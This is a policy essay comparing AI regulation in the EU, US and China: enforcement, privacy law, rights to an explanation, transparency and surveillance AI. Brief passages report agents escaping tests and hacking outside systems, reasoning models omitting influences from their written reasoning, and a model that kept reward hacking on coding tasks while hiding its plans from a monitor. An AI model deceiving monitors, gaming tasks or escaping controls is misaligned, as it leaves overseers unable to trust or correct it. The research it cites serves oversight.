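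The EU has also kept its timetable for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). National authorities, the Commission's AI Office and the EU's data protection supervisor share enforcement of the Act as a whole, according to *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026).

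Legal powers do not guarantee enforcement, and Davies and Vadlamannati found that competition between countries was strongest in enforcement. Early signs suggest that the Commission intends to use its new powers. PPC Land reports that the Commission secured access to Anthropic's Mythos model around the start of June, before those powers applied. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped tests and hacked outside systems.

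### China

China has regulated AI through a series of specific rules instead of one general law. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments where required and respect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry visible labels and hidden ones in its data. China's limits on biometric surveillance are much weaker when the state does the surveillance.

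These rules contradict the claim that American companies face unregulated competitors. But they are hard to compare with American and European safety law because they mainly control information. A chatbot can follow the Party's line on history and still help someone design a weapon. Chinese officials have also begun to address severe risks in the September 2026 safety framework and the planned AI law.

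There is some evidence that competition has restrained Chinese regulators. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, argues that China's leniency towards its AI industry may give domestic companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Reuters described China's final 2023 AI rules as much less onerous than the draft and linked the change to Beijing's wish to support the industry. China changed the rules well before Trump's deregulation, so the change cannot have been a response to it.

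In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not foreign access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The proposal came four months after the American block on Anthropic's models. China may have been imitating that block, responding to years of American restrictions on chip exports to China, or acting for other reasons.

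| Change | Main stated reason | Evidence that foreign rivalry mattered | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US revokes Biden's order (loosened)** | Protect American leadership | Officials said so | General deregulation, industry support |
| **US attempts to override state laws (mostly unsuccessful)** | Beat China, avoid conflicting rules | Officials and companies said so | Company lobbying, compliance costs |
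| **California and New York laws (tightened)** | Reduce catastrophic risk | None | Concern among state legislators |
| **US model reviews (tightened, but less than planned)** | National security | Fear of losing the American edge delayed the order | Calls from technology leaders |
| **US block on Anthropic's models (tightened, then lifted)** | Prevent misuse by foreign powers | Strong | Concern about the bypassed safeguards |
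| **EU delay of high-risk duties (loosened)** | Late standards, high costs | Indirect, through worries about competitiveness | Company lobbying |
| **EU ban on nudification apps (tightened)** | Protect victims | None | Public concern |
| **China's labelling rules (tightened)** | Help people identify AI content | None | Control of information |
| **China's proposed export controls (tightened)** | Prevent misuse | Plausible | Wish to keep valuable technology at home |

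These changes only partly fit the definition of a race to the bottom. The United States and the EU each loosened some rules, partly out of fear of a rival, though nobody can say how much that fear contributed. China has not responded in kind. The EU's delay comes closest to a matching response to American deregulation, but much of it was due to late technical standards. The United States and China have arguably copied each other in restricting access to their technology, but a country can do that and still have strict safety rules at home.

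### The Brussels Effect

The Brussels Effect works against a race to the bottom. In the example of governments A and B, if A's market is so large that B's companies follow A's rule everywhere, B gains almost nothing by weakening its own rule.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted that parts of the AI Act, then a proposal, would spread in this way. They call it a de facto effect when companies apply EU rules to products sold elsewhere, and a de jure effect when governments copy the rules into their own laws. A company will sell one compliant version worldwide if meeting EU rules outside the EU costs less than maintaining a separate version. This is more likely when developers must build the required feature in from the start, as with the quality of training data, than when they can add it at the end.

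Siegmann and Anderljung also argued that the effect is more likely when the EU market is too valuable to abandon, its rules are stricter than others, its regulators are competent, and customers keep buying even if compliance raises the price or lowers the quality. They expected a de facto effect mainly for high-risk products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and less for products that already differ between regions, such as credit scoring. High-risk systems made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

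The central part of this prediction has not been tested, because the high-risk duties only start to apply in December 2027. Early evidence is less favourable. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed AI products in Europe or kept them out, citing legal uncertainty. These companies were willing to treat Europe as a separate market, at least for a while. Lancieri and colleagues consider a Brussels Effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments now see AI as a matter of power and economic independence.

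The evidence that governments copy each other's AI laws is more mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to adopt EU-style rules, though they noted that China had already begun to write its own. China's rules on generative AI came into force a year before the EU's AI Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that American states' laws have moved closer to the EU's, but legislators worried about the same models might have reached the same ideas independently.

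Washington's own actions may also weaken the effect. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the June block on Anthropic's models a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. If the EU comes to depend less on American models, American companies will have less reason to design their products around European law. European developers would also have a stronger argument for lighter rules, because the EU would then be regulating its own AI companies instead of mostly foreign ones.

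## Privacy and the right to an explanation

Competition affects user rights differently from safety rules. A privacy law can keep a company from using data that a foreign rival uses freely. A right to an explanation can force a company to reveal methods it would rather keep secret, or to give up systems it cannot explain. The EU is considering a looser privacy rule for AI training, partly to help European companies compete, but has not passed it. The legal right to an explanation has grown stronger in Europe, while AI companies scored worse on a transparency index in 2025 than in 2024.

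### Whether privacy law holds AI back

People who blame privacy law for Europe's weakness in AI argue that more personal data makes better models, so the power with the strictest law falls behind. More data does help, but each addition helps less than the one before. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to their errors in predicting text:

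error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts during training, and D is the amount of training text in tokens, or word fragments. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the last term is about 0.16 and the total error is 1.94. Doubling the text reduces the last term to about 0.13 and the total by only 1.5%. Small reductions in this error can still bring noticeable gains in ability, so a developer that lost half its data would be worse off. The effect of a privacy law on developers therefore depends on how much useful text it removes.

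Personal data probably doesn't matter much to frontier models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes where developers get their data. Almost all of them use public datasets or text collected from the web, a supply that is close to exhausted. They add licensed material, text written by paid workers, and synthetic data produced by other AI models. Some also train on what users type into their products. Web pages contain plenty of personal information, but a language model needs them mainly to learn language and general knowledge. Personal data matters much more to systems that predict how individuals will behave, such as those used for credit scoring and targeted advertising, and to systems that recognise faces for the police.

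Outsiders cannot check the proportions. Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposed costs on business. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. After the law took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less data processing than the American ones. They estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative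 Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store and attribute the loss of about a third of them to the law. The number of new apps fell by half.

Both studies show that strict privacy law can discourage new products, though they cover the law's early years and neither measured the effect on frontier AI. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers a week after the law took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became more concentrated as large companies such as Google gained relative to small ones.

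The GDPR also burdens foreign rivals, because it covers any company that offers services to people in the EU. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. It began the training only in May 2025. But a company based in the EU must follow the GDPR for everyone's data, while an American company can train on Americans' data without it. This puts European developers at a disadvantage, although the lack of capital that Bradford emphasises probably matters more for building frontier models.

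### What people can demand from companies

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest", which the company must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. People can demand a copy of their data and have errors corrected, and in many cases they can have the data deleted or object to its use. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. AI makes deletion harder to enforce, because a developer can remove a record from a dataset much more easily than from a model already trained on it.

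China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021 and gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data, similar to those in EU law. It doesn't recognise legitimate interest as a general ground for processing personal data, so on paper a Chinese company has fewer ways than a European one to use data without consent. Companies may make reasonable use of information that is already public, which helps developers who collect text from the web. Fines can reach 5% of annual turnover. In 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, partly under this law, in a case that had begun as a national security review.

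The law restricts the Chinese state much less than it restricts companies. Public bodies don't have to tell people how their data is being used, or that it is being used at all, if another law requires secrecy or if notice would interfere with official duties. The same exceptions apply to the right to a copy of the data. A person in China can therefore demand information from a shopping app that the security services could refuse to give.

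The United States relies on laws for particular sectors and states instead of one general privacy law. Federal laws protect health records, credit reports and data about young children, among other things. About 20 states have broader laws. California's, for example, lets people see and delete their data and stop companies from selling it. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue for damages if they don't. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such lawsuit. Federal regulators can also act against deceptive practices and have ordered companies to delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data.

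| | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training AI on personal data without consent** | Possible on the ground of legitimate interest, but legally disputed | Possible on other listed grounds, including reasonable use of public information | Generally possible unless a sector or state law forbids it |
| **Seeing, correcting and deleting data** | General rights | General rights against companies | Depends on the state and the type of data |
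| **Main exceptions for the state** | National security falls outside the GDPR; police follow separate rules | Secrecy and official duties | National security and policing exemptions in federal records law |

Chinese companies face privacy rules on paper, contrary to a common claim. How much these rules help people in practice depends on regulators who answer to the Communist Party and can enforce them strictly one year and leniently the next.

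### The EU's plan to ease AI training

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR in the data part of the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. According to Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), they would still have to weigh people's rights, use as little data as possible, and honour an "unconditional right to object". The proposal would also have narrowed the definition of personal data and, according to Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*, relaxed some transparency duties.

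The Commission justifies the proposal by citing both competition and ordinary complaints about red tape. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) traces the proposal to Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness and says lower compliance costs are a core aim. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* quotes the Commission's argument that AI systems "rely on data, including personal data".

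National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first resisted the AI clause. The EU's data protection authorities advised in February 2026 that it was unnecessary, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a conference presentation. The Council's draft of 15 April rejected it, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The clause was still missing in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But on 21 October the governments agreed on a position that included it as Article 88 bis.

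The position keeps the current wording of the definition of personal data but treats pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, as not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. It allows sensitive data, such as health records, in training material only if the data got there by accident. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. People would have the existing right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR, which a company can override for compelling reasons. This is weaker than the unconditional right in the Commission's draft.

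Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much the clause would change. KIberblick points out that developers already rely on legitimate interest and would still have to weigh it against people's interests. On this reading, the clause mostly settles a legal dispute. The think tank CERRE welcomes that in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), because it believes legal uncertainty has held back European AI. The Austrian privacy group noyb reads the clause as a presumption that AI companies' interests always win. In its *AI* (2026), founder Max Schrems calls the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The wording about legitimate interest favours the milder reading, but companies would be harder to challenge if the law expressly approved their relying on it.

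Schrems also argues that the change would mainly help American and Chinese companies, which already hold far more data and capital than European ones. This objection is strong because the clause would apply to all companies. If Meta and a small French developer both gain easier access to personal data, Meta has much more of it to use. A government that weakens a right to help its companies compete can therefore leave them further behind.

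The negotiators in the European Parliament, which must also approve the law, are split over the same point. Aura Salla, a conservative who used to run Meta's EU affairs office, says Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it permits the use of data. The social democrat Marina Kaljurand says she cannot imagine Europe becoming more competitive by eroding fundamental rights. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the negotiators had more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so the final text could still change a great deal.

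Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Although Germany had asked for an assessment of the effects, its vote was not a defence of privacy, because it had also wanted to exempt some organisations from the GDPR altogether. Spain, by contrast, had wanted companies to justify any use of real people's data for training and to anonymise that data.

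It is unclear why the Council changed its position between April and October. Ireland, which took over the Council presidency in July, wrote the later draft, and noyb points out that most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters there. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, announcing the agreement, said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". That statement is consistent with both lobbying and a wish to keep up with rivals as reasons for the change.

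The evidence for a race to the bottom on privacy is incomplete. The EU has proposed lowering a standard, partly citing foreign rivalry, but has not yet done so. In the United States, industry cited China when it opposed a federal privacy law in 2022. Competition may have helped keep the US standard from rising, though companies had many other reasons to oppose the bill. No power has weakened its privacy law in response to a weaker one elsewhere. China passed its law three years after the GDPR took effect and borrowed heavily from it, and American states have added rights, although the federal government has not.

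### A refused loan in three legal systems

Privacy law also gives people a way to find out why a computer turned them down. Suppose a lender's model gives a loan applicant a score of 580, when approval requires 600. The applicant missed a payment last year and has high credit card balances. With neither problem, the score would have been 630. The missed payment alone would have reduced it to 610, and the high balances alone to 620. Together they reduce it to 580, because the model treats the combination as especially risky.

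In the EU, the applicant would start with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. It permits them in some cases, such as when a contract requires them, but the person can then ask for human review and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a lender can't avoid the rule by buying the score from another company.

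Article 15 entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The company might instead show how much different personal data would have changed the result. In the example, it could tell the applicant that without the missed payment the score would have been 620 and the lender would have approved the loan.

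Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its methods were trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides by weighing the secret against the person's right to know. Fear of helping a rival is no longer a sufficient reason to refuse an explanation, so competition is less able to erode the right.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the rules for such systems to December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a credit applicant could use Article 86 before then. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A new credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, entitles people to an explanation and human review for most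 consumer loans.

In China, the applicant would use Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. If a decision has a major effect on someone, they can demand an explanation and can refuse the decision if a computer made it alone. The article doesn't specify what an explanation must contain, so a lender could perhaps satisfy it with a general account of its scoring method, unless a regulator or court asked for more.

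In the United States, the applicant might not need to ask. Federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender to respond within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated in 2022 that a lender must give specific reasons however complex its algorithm is. The notice in this example would probably list the missed payment and the high card balances. If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors.

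| | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How the applicant gets an explanation** | On request | On request | Automatically, or on request after a notice |
| **What it must contain** | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data, in clear terms | Not specified | The specific main reasons |
| **Human review** | Yes, for most automated refusals | A right to refuse a purely automated decision | No general right |
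| **Beyond credit** | Most serious automated decisions | Automated decisions with a major effect | Only where a sector or state law provides it |

The American rule is narrow, but a borrower may find it the easiest to use. It dates from the 1970s, before governments worried about losing an AI race, and covers decisions by people as well as machines. Although the United States has the weakest general privacy law of the three, it has one of the most practical rights to an explanation, and competition with China has not removed that right.

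Europe's right to an explanation depends more on people asking for one, so the pending changes to access requests matter. The Council wants to let companies refuse unfounded or excessive requests more easily. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, and cites a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection. The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22, but the Council's draft had dropped that change by March, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

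Mei and Sag (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* that the GDPR and the AI Act use the language of fundamental rights to justify rules whose real purpose is to manage risks and keep a union of many states stable. They trace this to Europe's history of settling conflicts between states by pragmatic compromise. They say Europe must show that its rules work instead of relying on the prestige of rights, but they don't conclude that American law is better.

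The Digital Omnibus partly supports the view that Europe treats rights as a tool for managing risk. A government that regarded privacy as untouchable would not propose giving up some of it to save €5 billion. But the Dun & Bradstreet ruling is hard to describe as risk management. The court made the company account to one customer for the refusal of a €10-a-month phone contract, which threatened nobody's stability. Europe's legislators may well treat rights as a tool, but individuals can use those rights for their own purposes once they are written into law.

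### What a technical explanation can show

A lender can satisfy the law without fully understanding its model. Many lenders use statistical methods that divide a score among the factors behind it. One common method, based on Shapley values from game theory, adds the factors in every possible order and averages each factor's effect. In the loan example, the missed payment takes off 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added after the high balances, so its average effect is 30 points. The high balances take off an average of 20, which accounts for the rest of the fall from 630 to 580.

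Those numbers are a fair way to divide the blame, but the applicant can't tell from them what to do. Removing the missed payment would raise the score by 40 points, not 30. Each figure is the correct answer to a different question, so a legal duty to "explain" leaves the lender some choice about which to give. Neither figure shows why the model rates the combination as so risky, or whether that rating is justified.

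Large language models are much harder to explain, because they have billions of parameters and no list of named factors. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps by which one of Anthropic's models produced its answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, a plausible explanation that did not match the steps the researchers had observed. The tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

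Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like an explanation of the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether this reasoning is complete by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. These models are now old and the percentages may have changed, but the experiment shows why a lender should not copy a model's written reasoning into a refusal letter without checking it.

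Written reasoning can still reveal misconduct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that an OpenAI model often wrote down its plans to cheat on programming tasks, and that a second model could detect the cheating by reading them. When the researchers trained the model not to express such plans, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Companies that want written reasoning to remain useful for detecting misconduct therefore have to avoid this training, even though it would make the reasoning look better.

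### Whether competition rewards opacity

Commercial pressure could favour models whose reasoning nobody can read. Putting every step of reasoning into words takes computing power, and words may suit some problems poorly. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that passes its internal state from one step to the next without turning it into text. On some logic problems, it did better than a model that reasoned in words, and used fewer steps. If such designs prove cheaper or more capable at large scale, a developer that insists on readable reasoning could fall behind.

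Companies also have a competitive reason to hide a model's readable reasoning, because rivals can train their own models on it. OpenAI named "competitive advantage" among its reasons for not showing users the full reasoning of its o1 model in 2024. The worry has a basis, since Anthropic has complained about Chinese developers collecting millions of exchanges with its models.

But competition from China has also made an American company slightly more open. When DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, it showed users its full reasoning. Users liked this, so Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would show more of its models' thinking, and he credited R1 with changing the company's mind. In February OpenAI began to display a more detailed summary of the reasoning in one of its models, though still not the original text.

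The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a broader view of what companies disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build many products. Researchers at several American universities score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 indicators concern the resources behind a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its risks, and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven of the 13 companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public information, partly with the help of an AI agent, and gave companies the chance to respond.

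| Country | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | IBM 95, Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 43 |
| **Israel** | AI21 Labs 66 | 66 |
| **China** | DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 | 29 |
| **France** | Mistral 18 | 18 |

American companies score higher on average than Chinese ones mostly because of IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses. The other seven American companies average 31, almost the same as the two Chinese companies. Mistral, the only EU company, is under the strictest law but scores lower than either Chinese company. There are too few companies outside the United States for the national averages to mean much, but American companies' scores range from 14 to 95, a spread far too wide for pressure from China to explain.

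The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that fall comes from changes to the index, which replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy. But companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and some companies withdrew information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer discloses how much computing power and energy its model needed. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report, and Google was late with the documents for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

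Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than industry-wide pressure. The success of companies that sell to businesses suggests that some customers reward disclosure. The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI and Google, and all five finished in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. The researchers don't expect market forces to improve disclosure about training data, and they see a case for legal requirements.

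Disclosure about models is therefore the more likely example of a race to the bottom, because it seems to have fallen and companies say they fear copying. However, the index cannot separate the effect of foreign rivals from that of domestic ones. The clearest response to a foreign rival, OpenAI's to DeepSeek, was to disclose more. The legal right to an explanation does not fit the pattern. European judges strengthened it in 2025, during the supposed race, and the main setback since then, the delay to Article 86, came from the wider postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules.

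## State surveillance as a source of advantage

A government that constantly films its citizens collects data that no company could gather alone. Some economists argue that this helps the country's companies lead in face recognition. In the cycle they describe, a police force buys face-recognition software, and the supplier gains income and a large stock of surveillance video, which it uses to train better software. The supplier then sells the improved products to shops, foreign governments and the police. The police can now watch more people and collect more data.

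In August 2018, a city police department in China's Heilongjiang province hired an AI company to supply a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. If such contracts gave China a lasting lead in AI, democracies would have a reason to loosen their own limits on surveillance.

Three studies test parts of the loop. Two of them use the same records of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 of those contracts were between public security agencies and these companies.

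### Why Chinese police buy face recognition

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared police purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news sources reported in China between 2014 and 2020. In simplified form, their model is:

police purchases of AI next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + other factors

They measured unrest and police purchases of face-recognition AI in standard deviations (typical distances from the average). They estimated β at about 0.20, so when unrest in a prefecture (a district around a city) rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.20 standard deviations more face-recognition AI in the next quarter.

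Something else, such as rapid economic growth, could cause both unrest and police purchases of software. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked separately at unrest they could attribute to the weather. Thunder or rain can affect whether people protest on a given day, but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. For this unrest, β was higher, at 0.35 to 0.38.

Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would not show whether the software works. The study instead tested whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI. An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. The main estimate for police AI was only weakly significant, so this finding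 is the least certain part of the study.

Suppliers also benefited. A company whose first government contract came from police in an area with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, including about five for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export rose by three to four percentage points more than for companies whose first contract came from another public body in a similar area.

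The researchers inferred the police's motives from the timing of purchases, and their data on unrest come from reporting on a country that censors its media. They found similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes it less likely that censorship explains the results. They also caution that this loop is not the main reason for China's political stability or its success in AI.

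The loop may partly limit itself. If police buy software after unrest and the software reduces unrest, they have less reason to buy more. The study measured each step separately, so it can't show whether the loop as a whole speeds up or slows down.

### What government data is worth

A police contract brings a company money, prestige and political connections as well as data. To isolate the effect of data, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) compares companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with many surveillance cameras per person to those whose first contract came from a prefecture with few.

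Over three years, the companies with access to more cameras released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2% over companies' output before their contracts. They also released 2.9 more products for government, so police work did not displace their commercial work.

The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, although the companies with access to more cameras were older and had more capital. The result held when the researchers allowed for these differences and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai. But they did not know how much data each company received, so they used the number of cameras as a substitute. The gap was also slow to appear, and after 18 months it was about half a product, too small to distinguish from chance. The number of products is a poor measure of profits, and the program that sorted products by customer was right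 only about 72% of the time.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that a country needs mass surveillance to compete. Beraja and colleagues point out that governments also hold health records and satellite data that could help AI companies in the same way. A democracy could share some of this data under strict conditions without using facial surveillance. An earlier version of the paper, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), also modelled the downsides of demand from a surveillance state, which may raise growth but can also distort innovation and draw resources away from other work.

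### Who sells surveillance AI abroad

China is the largest exporter of surveillance AI, but most sales come from other countries. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, used company announcements and news reports to collect 1,636 export deals from 2008 to 2021. China accounted for 250 of them, the United States for 215, and the other 34 exporting countries for more than 70%. In "smart city" systems, which monitor urban areas, China had 158 deals and Germany came second with 124. Western companies have also sold to China. In 2018 the German company Bosch announced that it had equipped the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao with security systems.

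The table gives the average number of deals per importing country, for the world's 100 largest economies:

| Importing countries | From China | From the United States | From elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mature democracies** | 1.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| **Autocracies and weak democracies** | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies buy more than twice as much as autocracies and weak democracies, probably in part because they are richer. Those two groups make only about a quarter of their deals with China, so they could probably find other suppliers if China stopped selling.

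China differs from the United States in who buys its surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues allowed for importers' wealth and distance, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies such as robotics. They found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports had no clear bias either way. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, its chance of buying surveillance AI from China that year rose by seven to ten percentage points. The researchers found no such pattern for purchases from the United States, or for mature democracies buying from China.

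The effect of the exports on the countries that buy them is less clear. Elections tended to become less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more from China during unrest. But the decline was about as large, though less certain, among those that bought from the United States. Beraja and colleagues think a government's decision to tighten control may lead to both the purchases and the worse elections.

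The study has values for only about 5% of deals, so it mostly counts deals regardless of size. American companies may also not disclose sales to autocracies, although the main results were similar when American exports were excluded. The records end in 2021, before the latest restrictions on technology trade.

A 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that 75 countries were using surveillance AI from any supplier. It found Chinese suppliers in 63 countries and American ones in 32. Risse's *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* overstates China's role by citing the report for the claim that at least 75 countries had Chinese surveillance AI.

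### Whether face recognition helps with general-purpose AI

The loop would matter much more to the wider AI competition if skill in face recognition carried over to general-purpose models, but there is little sign that it does. Street video helps train face-recognition programs, while language models learn mostly from text. The two studies of Chinese companies covered only face-recognition firms, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether progress there came at the expense of other kinds of AI.

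National rankings also suggest that skill in face recognition is largely separate from skill in building general-purpose models. In an American government test of face-recognition accuracy cited in *AI-tocracy*, Chinese companies took the top four places, and Chinese and Russian companies together took five of the top ten. Yet the best general-purpose models are American, and Russia is not a major developer of them. China's best-known language-model companies also have origins outside police surveillance. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Zhipu out of research at Tsinghua University.

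Some benefits of surveillance work could still carry over to other kinds of AI. Companies whose police contracts gave them a lot of data also wrote more software for storing and managing data, which is useful in any kind of AI. Engineers can change fields, and a surveillance company can spend its profits on language models, as SenseTime, one of China's largest face-recognition companies, has done. But these benefits don't depend on surveillance, since a large contract from a hospital system or an army could also provide them.

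AI may help state surveillance more than surveillance helps AI, because general-purpose models can search messages and describe video far more cheaply than human analysts. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly over the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance.

### Biometric surveillance in the three powers

Biometric systems identify people by physical traits such as their faces. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using them to identify people in public places in real time, with three main exceptions. Police may use them to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act also bans companies from building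 face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the web or security cameras.

Police can still search recorded footage. The Act classes this as high-risk, so most of the safeguards for it are among the duties the EU has postponed to December 2027. Risse reports criticism of the Act's broad national security exceptions and of the uses it permits in asylum and migration control. The Act also doesn't stop European companies from exporting systems that police in the EU are not allowed to use.

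The United States has no general federal law on police use of face recognition, although some states and cities restrict it. Federal use has grown since 2025, mainly for immigration enforcement. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport and tracking departures. That year ICE officers also began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with photographs in government databases. ICE is also a customer of Clearview AI, which built its database by taking billions of photographs from the web. The EU now bans building face recognition databases this way.

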